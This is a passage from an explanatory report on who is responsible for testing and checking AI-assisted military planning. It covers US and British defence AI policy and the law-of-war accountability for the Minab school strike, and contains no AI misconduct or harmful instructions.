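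A waiver removes a test without assigning anyone else to check what the test would have covered. Suppose the board lets a planning tool into service without testing how it handles outdated records. The planners know that the Pentagon normally tests its software, so they may assume that it tested this too. A waiver would be much safer if users were told what had not been tested and who would check it instead.

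Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how many testers there are and how reliable the software has to be. If a tool makes errors at a rate e, the chance that it gets through n randomly chosen test cases without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below e, testers need enough error-free cases to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

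Testing for an error rate of 1 per cent requires 299 cases. Four testers who each score one case an hour, eight hours a day, would finish in ten days. Testing for 0.1 per cent would require 2,995 cases and take them about 94 days. A month is therefore enough for a useful test if the cases are ready beforehand and the testers have no other work.

The four testers may well have other work. In May the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. If each company released three models a year, a new one would arrive every 15 days. The four testers could then run 480 cases on each, enough to show an error rate below about 0.6 per cent if they found no errors.

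Such a result holds only for the version tested and for tasks like those in the test. Older military AI did one task and stayed the same, so testing it once made some sense. A language model does many tasks, and its maker keeps changing it. A good score on summarising cables is little evidence of how well the model handles fuel tables, and an update may change its performance on both.

Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed testing could defeat its own purpose, because operators avoid a tool when nobody knows how it fails. The experiments on automation bias suggest that operators are at least as likely to trust the tool because it usually works.

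### Assurance in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gives equal prominence to four aims: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI systems must be reliable, robust and controllable, and testing and verification must confirm that they are.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not identify the office responsible for assurance or fund it. They are right about the main passage, which gives the duty to the "national security enterprise". The memorandum defines this as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role. Giving the duty to all of them leaves it unclear who must carry it out.

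Later, more specific passages required the director of national intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The same officials also had to write a joint strategy on risk management and assurance. Critics therefore overstate the gap somewhat, although these passages do not identify who applies the methods to a particular planning tool. The joint strategy is also mainly about security, and protecting a program from tampering would not reveal that its makers had chosen the wrong fuel rate.

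Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month. Its public text calls for making frontier models available "without delay" but contains no such deadline. The 30-day target is in the January strategy.

The accountability aim makes commanders and agency heads answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting civil liberties. It does not cover planning errors such as sending a brigade out with too little fuel.

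The memorandum also bars companies from having the power to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if forces depend on that system. This protects a headquarters from losing its tools during an operation, but it also means that a vendor who discovers a dangerous default can't correct it everywhere without approval. Somebody in the government has to receive the warning, approve the correction and tell the units, and the memorandum doesn't assign that job.

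Contracts could fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from an American law firm, expects the four aims to become contract requirements. One requirement could be a plain list of what the software compares and what it leaves to the user. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has separately told vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That policy limits a company's power to forbid a use, but it need not stop the company from warning that it has never tested the model for that use.

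### What happens inside the Pentagon

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes a 14 October report by government auditors on how Pentagon projects apply the department's guidelines on responsible AI. The report is based on a survey of officials from ten projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

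Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give reliable percentages, and some were at an early stage. Still, if an official helping to build a system doesn't know who will monitor it, the planners who receive it are unlikely to know either. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way a department instruction is.

The office that manages education on the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. With three people for 300 projects, the office can publish advice but can't examine much software. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and define its AI oversight body's responsibilities more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

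Offices may also fail to learn from each other. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended in April that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Without a record of these lessons, a programme office can unknowingly buy a tool with the same fault that another office has already found in its own.

The Pentagon has written a much clearer rule for computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes and must treat it as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams also keep a record of the models, versions and important datasets they used.

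A programmer who uses AI to write the fuel calculator must have the code reviewed, but neither Directive 3000.09 nor NSPM-11 requires the same of a planner who uses AI to write the fuel annex. The code rule would be fairly easy to apply to plans. A headquarters could treat every figure drafted by software as unverified until a named person had compared it with its source. Code is easier to review than a plan in one respect, since programmers can run it many times before anyone depends on it.

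### Britain's responsible-AI officers

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, explicitly covers tools for developing courses of action and planning logistics. It exempts common office assistants when the resulting material carries little risk, though users must still check what the assistants produce. An officer who drafts a fuel annex with an office assistant is probably not exempt, because the annex is risky even if the tool is ordinary. The officer has to realise this, since the software looks the same for risky and routine work.

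The policy separates requirements from recommendations. It requires products made with the help of AI to carry a statement that AI was involved. A battalion that receives a labeled annex knows to be careful with it, but can't tell from the label which figures came from a database and which from a language model.

Two recommendations go further. For high-risk products, the person who bears the risk of the decision should have access to information on how developers built and tested the AI. When AI gives an operator advice, staff should identify other sources of the same information and establish where those sources came from. This comes close to requiring an independent check. A planner who followed it would discover that the map and the route database took their bridge limits from the same survey. But it is only a recommendation, and the ministry calls the whole policy an "aiming point or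 ideal end state".

Seventeen parts of British defence, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers make sure their organisations have suitable rules, training and ways to report problems. They also submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. They do not develop, test or certify software, and they can delegate much of their work to experts.

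Naming a senior officer therefore does not assign anyone to do the testing. The Army's officer would be responsible for ensuring that there was a process for testing the fuel program, but somebody further down would still have to enter the cross-country route. A planner who knows that a general is in charge of responsible AI could easily believe that somebody has already done so.

The bigger obstacle is a shortage of qualified staff, which all the senior officers' statements identified as a problem and the ministry calls the most significant challenge they raised. The ministry also reports that contract terms are inconsistent and that some organisations cannot yet judge what suppliers offer. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the ministry does not expect suppliers to appoint an equivalent officer, although many have similar roles. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every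 two years, so a review was due by about November 2026.

### Where the duties remain open

The table compares the six duties with these rules and with the doctrine on targets and movement data. Contracts, classified policies and local procedures may fill some of the gaps, but a planner can't count on that.

| Duty | Usual holder | What the rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep source data current | Data owner | Who maintains the main US target database | Who corrects it when another program reveals an error |
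| Test the software | Test authority | Who oversees tests of weapons (3000.09) and who writes test methods for AI (NSPM-11) | Who tests a planning tool, and who retests it after an update |
| State its limits | Vendor, through the programme office | What a weapon's display must show its operators (3000.09) | Whether planners get a list of what the software does not check |
| Check each output | Staff section | Checks on targets and movement data (doctrine) and labels on AI products (JSP 936) | Who checks the other figures that software drafts |
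| Approve the plan | Commander | That the commander decides | Whether the commander learns which checks nobody did |
| Stop its use | Commander or programme office | How to switch off a weapon's functions (3000.09) and limits on the vendor's power to do so (NSPM-11) | Who withdraws a faulty planning tool and warns other units |

Approving the plan is the most clearly assigned duty, but it may involve no checking. A commander can close some of the other gaps without waiting for Washington or London, because any headquarters can appoint the named validators that the captains at Fort Polk recommended. But a single headquarters can't properly test a language model or correct a national database. For those duties, it can only find out who is responsible and ask what they have done.

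### The case for fewer approvals

Delay has drawbacks too. KJZZ reported that in a January speech, Hegseth described military AI as a race and argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Gulf deployment of 1990 provides some support for his argument, since even an imperfect tool might have saved time for the planners who worked out the early airlift by hand.

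Removing an approval doesn't always remove a check. Suppose five offices must approve a planning tool one after another, and each takes six days. If one office tests the tool and the other four only read its report, dropping those four saves 24 days and loses no tests. The remaining test may even improve, because the tester no longer expects other offices to catch mistakes.

Hegseth applied some of these ideas in a 28 September memo on defences against drones, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Each approval step gets a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the equipment. Approvers can allow limited use while the paperwork continues, if testing points to a low or manageable risk.

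The memo does not cover planning software, but much of it would apply. Giving every approval step an owner is a good remedy for mutual reliance. With a limited approval, a staff could use a new model to summarise documents while testers were still examining its fuel tables.

Two of the memo's other rules would need care. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, but the summary mentions no similar duty for one who agrees, which makes it easier to say yes. Officials must also reuse another organisation's test results for the same configuration or use. This saves a lot of duplicate work, but a fuel program that did well in a country with good roads might do badly in a desert. A headquarters can accept another's test results if it confirms that its own conditions match those of the test.

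A rough calculation can show when a test is worth the wait. Let b be the benefit of using the tool for one day, T the length of the test in days, p the chance that the test finds a serious fault, and H the harm that the fault would otherwise do. Waiting makes sense when

p × H > b × T.

Suppose a tool saves a staff 20 hours a day, so delaying its use for a ten-day test loses them 200 hours. If the test has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would take 5,000 hours to fix, it saves 500 hours on average, which justifies the delay. If the worst likely fault would take only 500 hours to fix, the same chance of finding it saves an average of 50, and the staff should start using the tool without the test. Hours are a poor measure of the harm from a strike on the wrong building, so targeting software would justify a much longer test.

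### Three proposals for the staff

Researchers and officers have proposed several ways to change who does the checking. A useful test of each is whether it would have caught the brigade's fuel error or only given the planner someone else to rely on.

CSET recommends that military units appoint a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the safety officers they already have. The officer would pass on guidance, teach colleagues about AI, and record and report its failures. CSET also wants commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which staff may use a decision tool. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination, and units would renew their certification regularly.

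This proposal works best for stating the software's limits and stopping its use. A responsible-AI officer who learned that the program used a road rate could warn the planners and report the fault so that other brigades heard about it. The British ministry says that having working-level officers like this, with a clear route to the senior officer, is a model for success, but it gives no figures on errors found or prevented.

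The responsible-AI officer's title could mislead people about what the officer checks. A planner may assume that the officer has checked an annex because AI wrote it, while the officer assumes that the logistics section has checked it because it is about fuel. The fuel figure would then go unchecked despite the added officer. The written appointment should therefore list what the officer does not check. Certification should also expire when the software changes, because a unit certified on one model may be using another two months later.

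In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that someone who works with an opaque AI system in war or medicine should think and act less like the user of a tool and more like the handler of a dog. A handler knows what the animal can do, when it becomes unreliable and when to hold it back, and answers for what happens after letting it loose. Wood thinks this approach makes human responsibility easier to trace, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect and only a starting point.

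Wood also distinguishes several meanings of trust. A system may be capable of a task without doing it reliably in all conditions. It may also find enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them. Similarly, a planner who sees that a program schedules roads well might wrongly conclude that it also checks bridges.

A good handler would probably have experimented with the fuel program and noticed that changing the ground didn't change its figures. The approach also makes it harder to blame the software's maker for a failure that the handler could have foreseen. But a handler learns a dog's habits over years, and under a 30-day adoption target a headquarters could get a new model before anyone has learned how the old one behaves. Knowing how the software behaves also doesn't help with bad data, such as a database entry that lists a destroyed bridge as open. When 50 officers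 use the same model, each may think that one of the others is its handler, so the headquarters has to name a handler for each product.

The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely keeping the experienced officers who coordinate that information and answer for it. A smaller headquarters is easier to move and hide. The commentary also warns that deep cuts would leave too few people to cope when a network fails or a section chief is killed, and suggests trying the idea in one headquarters first.

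A smaller staff might make it clearer who checks what. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, reducing the number of officers who could check from ten to three lowers the chance that nobody checks from 7.7 to 3.2 per cent. If the smaller staff keeps the experienced officers, it also keeps the people most likely to notice that 67,500 litres is too little.

Reviewers have limited time. Suppose a staff has 25 people who produce information and 15 who review it, and it cuts the producers to 10. If software then triples the number of drafts, the same 15 reviewers can spend only a third as much time on each one.

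The producers may also have been doing checks that nobody had written down. The commentary suggests making many of the cuts among the people who maintain running estimates. One of them may be a lieutenant who phones the battalions every evening to ask how much fuel they have. If software takes over the estimate, the calls may stop, and the experienced reviewer would then lose an independent check. Junior officers also learn what a plausible fuel figure looks like by producing estimates, so a headquarters that stops giving them this work may run short of experienced reviewers in ten years.

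The organisers of a trial could measure some of this by planting the same errors in the plans of a reduced staff and an ordinary one, including a few in the shared database. Before cutting any post, they could also ask the person who holds it which figures they check and whom they phone.

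## Who is legally responsible for a faulty plan

Most planning errors break no law of war. If the brigade in the earlier example runs out of fuel, it endangers its own soldiers, and the Army can discipline the officers involved. The law of war matters when a faulty plan leads to an attack on the wrong people or the wrong building. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take every feasible step to confirm that the targets are military and not civilian.

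A staff officer who builds a target list is planning an attack, and the commander who approves it is deciding upon one, so both have the duty. But the article doesn't divide the checking between them, so each could leave it to the other. It also doesn't mention software. A program cannot owe a legal duty, so the people who use it remain fully bound by theirs.

### What counts as feasible

When they joined the protocol, several countries said that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A 1996 treaty on landmines, which the United States has ratified, defines feasible precautions in nearly the same words.

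Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that there is no standard list of checks because each strike needs its own. A patrol under fire may have only binoculars and one minute, while a headquarters that attacks a fixed building on a date it chooses can order a new image and search public sources. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current target data.

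What is feasible also depends on a person's position. A captain who has to validate 240 targets in a twelve-hour shift has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the captain can check only 24. Much more is feasible for the commander, who can assign more captains, shorten the list or postpone the attack. If only the captain's time counted, a headquarters could reduce its legal duty by understaffing the work.

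Courts judge commanders' decisions by the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully destroying property in northern Norway. Rendulic had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the tribunal considered how the situation had looked to him. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described a test of whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who never opens the file on a target would fail that test, even if they sincerely believed the target was military.

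### What binds the United States

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and it is not a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). It has ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law, also binds it. Gabor Rona, a law professor who helped draft the ICC's definitions of crimes, writes in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that the duty to take precautions is one of these rules and that the United States does not dispute this.

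The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets out the American version of the duty. Its 2023 update requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available and to take feasible precautions to verify the target. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, they must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the information indicates otherwise, though they may still act "at the speed of relevance". An earlier edition, quoted by Lawfare, said the law contained no presumption that a person or object was civilian.

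The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* supports allowing commanders to attack despite some doubt, provided they act in good faith, consider the available information and take feasible steps to verify the target. A staff that honestly believes a building is a barracks, but could easily have checked and didn't, has therefore not met the manual's standard.

### Relying on somebody else's check

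No commander can personally confirm every fact in a plan, and the law does not require it. According to Völkerrechtsblog, commanders who attack from a distance normally depend on intelligence services for information but remain responsible for assessing it.

*The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* explains that to make a reasonable decision, a commander needs a fair picture of how good the sources, data and methods are, what remains uncertain and what else could explain the evidence. A commander can ask the same about software. For a proposed target, the commander can ask which records the program compared, how old they were and what else the building might be, since a green tick on the screen doesn't provide this information.

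A commander can reasonably rely on a subordinate's check when the subordinate was assigned the check, had the skill, time and evidence to do it, and reports having done it. A commander who learns that the captain doing the check had three minutes per target no longer has a good reason to rely on the result. Relying on software is reasonable for a comparison that testers have shown it makes well with similar data. For example, a staff may trust a program to match coordinates against a no-strike list, but the program's accuracy at matching doesn't show that the list is up to date.

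### Five ways to hold somebody responsible

An invented case shows how the routes to responsibility differ. The same brigade plans to shell a warehouse on the far bank before crossing the river. The brigade's planning software takes the building from a three-year-old record that lists it as an ammunition store, and puts a green tick beside it. The tick means only that the coordinates are complete and the building is not on the restricted list.

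The intelligence officer, whose job is to confirm what the building is, does not look at recent images, thinking the software has already compared them with the record. The company that made the software left that comparison to the staff and said so in an appendix to the manual. Families from a bombed town have lived in the warehouse for six months, and a drone image in another folder shows their washing lines. The colonel approves the plan, and the shells kill 20 people.

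Under the 1907 Hague Convention, a state that breaks the rules must pay compensation where the case demands it. The state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if nobody identifies which officer was at fault. The brigade could easily have looked at the drone image, so the state has very probably broken its duty to verify. Buying the software from a company does not change the state's responsibility.

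Collecting the compensation is harder, because few courts can hear a case against a state without its consent. States sometimes settle, as the United States did in 1996 in a case before the International Court of Justice over the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. As part of the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability.

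An officer who plans or approves an attack commits a war crime only by breaking the law of war with a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians or civilian objects. Article 32 of the statute excludes criminal responsibility if a mistake of fact meant that the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The colonel meant to hit that building but believed it held ammunition, so a prosecutor could not prove an intention to attack civilians.

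The number of deaths does not change this. Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines war crimes in attack decisions by conduct, not result. A colonel who knowingly aimed at the families would therefore be guilty even if every shell missed.

Suppose instead that the intelligence officer had warned the colonel that the record was three years old and nobody had looked at the drone images, and the colonel had replied that there was no time. The colonel might then have been reckless, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

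Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, while the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) points out that those who accept recklessness rely mainly on the decisions of international tribunals, although states have primary responsibility for trying war crimes.

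The question also arose after an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) considered the killing of the civilians accidental and either reckless or negligent, but called criminal responsibility complicated. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) proposes, among other reforms, legal responsibility for recklessness. This would settle the matter for the colonel who was warned, but not for the one who knew nothing.

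Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, the fact that a subordinate committed a breach does not clear a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The superior's responsibility may be "penal or disciplinary", so a superior can face consequences even for a breach that is not a crime.

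Article 28 of the Rome Statute is narrower because it applies only when subordinates commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction. A military commander is responsible if they knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take reasonable measures. For a civilian superior, such as a minister, the prosecutor must show that they knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Just Security applies this more lenient civilian test to commanders, which makes command responsibility look harder to prove than it is.

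In the warehouse case, the general above the colonel is probably not criminally responsible, because the colonel made an honest mistake and there was no crime to prevent or punish. The software's error was not a crime either, since a program cannot commit one. If the colonel had ignored the warning and a court treated that as a crime, a general who learned of it and did nothing could be guilty too.

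Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, covers dereliction of duty. According to Just Security, prosecutors have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They do not have to prove intent to harm civilians.

Neglect of duty under Article 92 is the most likely charge against the intelligence officer, who had a specific check to do and skipped it. An honest mistake is no defence if it was careless. The colonel is less exposed to this charge without the warning, unless supervising the target checks was plainly part of the colonel's job. Article 92 could also apply to the brigade's fuel shortage, which the law of war does not cover.

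The duty to check a plan can come from a regulation, an order, a standard operating procedure or the custom of the service. A written list naming the validators would therefore make a case much easier to prove, and it would protect officers who were never assigned to check the plan. Without such a list, each officer can plausibly say that it was someone else's job.

The ICC can try a contractor's employees but not the company itself. An employee who knowingly helped to commit a war crime could face trial, but these engineers knew nothing about the warehouse. An employee who sat with the staff and edited the target list would be in a different position, because that person might be helping to plan the attack.

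The families could try to sue the company in an American court for defective design. The Supreme Court limited such claims in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. Under that ruling, a military supplier has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

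The last condition gives a software company a legal reason to disclose what its product does not check. The first condition could be harder to meet. If the company's engineers decided on their own that the tick would ignore a record's age, the government may never have approved that feature.

The families would face a further obstacle because the deaths happened in combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of the Iranian airliner's passengers against the government and companies that had worked on the ship's combat system. Courts have since disagreed about how closely the military must control a contractor's work for the contractor to be shielded from such claims. The government is in a stronger position than the families because it can enforce its contract with the company and sue for fraud if the company lied about what the software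 did.

The warning makes a large difference to the colonel and almost none to the state.

| Route | If the colonel knew of no problem | If the colonel ignored a warning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Probably owes compensation | Probably owes compensation |
| Colonel, for a war crime | Probably not guilty, because of the mistake of fact | Possibly guilty, if recklessness is enough |
| General above the colonel | Probably no crime, but must deal with the breach | Possibly guilty, if they should have known and did not act |
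| Military discipline | Strong case against the intelligence officer | Strong case against the colonel, weaker against the intelligence officer |
| Company | Probably not liable to the families | Probably not liable to the families |

### Who ought to take the blame

Army regulations reflect the military's traditional view by making commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. The Pentagon applies the same idea to AI. It told Bloomberg, in a statement published by NDTV, that its technology "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision".

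This rule has practical advantages. Everyone knows before the operation who will answer for it, and the commander has the authority to assign checks and delay an attack. But the rule mostly affects careers. The colonel in the warehouse case could lose command of the brigade without having committed a crime. The intelligence officer could also know that the colonel will answer for the operation and still not know to open the drone image.

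Some philosophers doubt that the commander can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of that name. Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and user may both lack enough control to deserve blame.

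Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmers of an autonomous weapon could not foresee its particular choices and may have warned about its limits. The officer who sent it out did not control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

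Critics reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot predict exactly how it will go wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that society already deals with this problem in engineering by deciding how often a bridge or a machine may fail. Those who field a machine that fails more often than the limit allows are to blame, while a rare failure within the limit may be nobody's fault.

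For planning software, the critics have the better case. Anyone who has used language models knows that they sometimes omit things, even if nobody could have predicted that one would leave a particular paragraph out of a summary. The officer can open the original report. In the warehouse case, even the missing comparison was predictable, since the company had described it in the manual. Sparrow's argument would be stronger if the software struck targets by itself, or proposed them too quickly for anyone to examine.

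The remaining difficulty is what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which several people each contribute a little to a bad result and no single contribution seems serious enough to punish. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials described the Minab strike as an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. Mutual reliance makes the problem worse, because each person can say they had some reason to expect a check elsewhere.

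The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator often had little control over what happened. The reprimand an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 may be an example, since Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

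A named validator could be blamed for a faulty plan without having had enough time to check it. If a headquarters writes one captain's name beside 240 targets and allows three minutes for each, too little for a real check, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload. The captain still has some, particularly for signing that all 240 were checked. A validator therefore needs enough time, access to the original evidence and the authority to stop the plan, and should be able to record that a target is unchecked without being punished.

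### The legal findings on Minab

Lawyers who have written about the strike mostly agree that the United States broke the duty to take precautions. Rona considers this almost certain, and Just Security finds the failure hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible". Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) treats the reported use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

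The school was a fixed building that had changed use about ten years earlier, commercial images showed the change, and the United States chose when to begin the campaign. The government could argue in its defence that a surprise attack on 1,000 targets had great military value and left little time. That argument explains haste on the day better than it explains why the error went uncorrected for years, or why nobody looked at the building again in the weeks before.

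Commentators agree less on distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed only at military targets. Just Security calls the strike a violation on its face because the building was a school, although it notes that the American approach accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief. Rona doubts that the attackers broke the rule if they sincerely thought the building belonged to the base. The disagreement has little effect on the state's responsibility, because the failure to verify is enough to establish it.

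It matters more for individuals. Rona recalls that the drafters of the Rome Statute deliberately left out a crime of failing to take precautions because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment. A lawyer therefore usually has to find another offence that fits in order to call the strike a war crime under international law.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts believe the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so the school was not damaged by a stray missile or by an attack on the base next door.

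The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence. It concluded that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission's case depends on that finding. Rona wrote in March that lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not care what it will hit, and a mere mistake would not fit that description.

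Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* made a different distinction. If the attackers had failed to identify the building as a school, it said, this would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of the law. If they had known a school stood beside the base and attacked without precautions, the strike would have been reckless and would need investigating as a war crime. The public evidence so far fits the first description better, because nobody has shown that the people who approved the target knew about the school.

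Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays CNN's account that commanders bypassed alerts. That account makes recklessness more plausible, but a commander could bypass an alert about an old record without knowing that the target was a school.

Suppose each of 1,000 old records has a one in 200 chance of describing a building that has since become civilian. The chance that at least one of them does is

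1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99 per cent. A commander who approves the whole list can be almost sure that it contains a civilian building, although the risk for any one target is only half a per cent. A court that considered each attack separately might not call that risk substantial. One that considered the decision to approve the list without further checks probably would. The duty to verify applies to each target, but the reported decision to bypass the alerts seems to have covered many at once.

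Evidence that a state knew of a risk may not show that any one person did. An analyst noticed the changes at the school in 2019, and commanders in 2026 reportedly knew that many records were old. Together, these facts support the mission's statement that "the US" was aware of a risk, but a criminal conviction would require a defendant who was personally aware of it. It would also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the mission's "reasonable grounds to believe".

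The Straits Times reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but most other accounts trace the strike to the building's old label. Both could be true, since the commander may have been expected somewhere on the base. If the United States was pursuing a person who might soon leave, it could do less checking than for an ordinary building, though someone could still have looked up what the building was.

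The US government rejected the findings without answering them in detail. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict and accused the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible and noted that the administration had left the council. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but the mission accused the United States of recklessness, which does not require intent to hit a school.

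Some critics of the UN fact-finding mission share its concerns. Rona (2026) wrote in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the available evidence shows a violation of the law of war. They address American accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Separating the two questions is sensible because a clear breach by the state does not show that any one officer is guilty.

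In a March article, Rona argues that failing to take adequate precautions to spare a school can be a war crime under US law. The War Crimes Act covers violations of certain Hague rules, one of which requires attackers to take all necessary steps, as far as possible, to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that a school can count as such a building. The argument is plausible but untested, and the rule does not mention schools. The Justice Department first charged anyone under the Act in 2023, 27 years after Congress passed it, over the treatment of a prisoner in Ukraine.

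Rona sees no prospect of such a case under the present administration. But the Act allows the death penalty when a victim dies, so there is no time limit, and a later administration could prosecute anyone who had not received a presidential pardon. Rona thinks those who set the policies behind the strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. A prosecutor would still have to show that a policy, such as the cuts to civilian-harm staff, helped cause the strike.

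Just Security considers dereliction of duty under Article 92 the most realistic charge, if investigators can trace the failure to update the data to a particular person. That may be difficult because two organisations and several reviewers handled the record over the years. According to Just Security, Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or the Secretary of War.

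An officer might reply that they expected Maven to flag old records. Whether that was reasonable depends on what users had learned from trainers, manuals and the screen, and that information is not public. If an instructor had said that the software checked the age of the intelligence, the officer would have a fair excuse, and the instructor's superiors would have to account for the instruction. The excuse would be much weaker if the officer had assumed this only because Maven usually worked well.

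Palantir's legal position looks fairly strong if, as people familiar with its contracts say, the government kept primary responsibility for data quality. Relatives who sued the company in the United States would also have to overcome the *Koohi* decision. Palantir would be more exposed to liability if it knew that users misunderstood Maven and didn't tell the government, but no public evidence shows this.

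Iran's vice president for legal affairs said in November that Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the ICC, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying Iranian state television. The suits are unlikely to succeed because American law bars most claims over combat, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that one state's courts generally cannot hear claims over what another state's forces did in war. Criminal cases against individuals are more feasible in countries whose laws cover war crimes committed abroad, and Rona warns that Americans involved in the strike could be at risk if they travel there.

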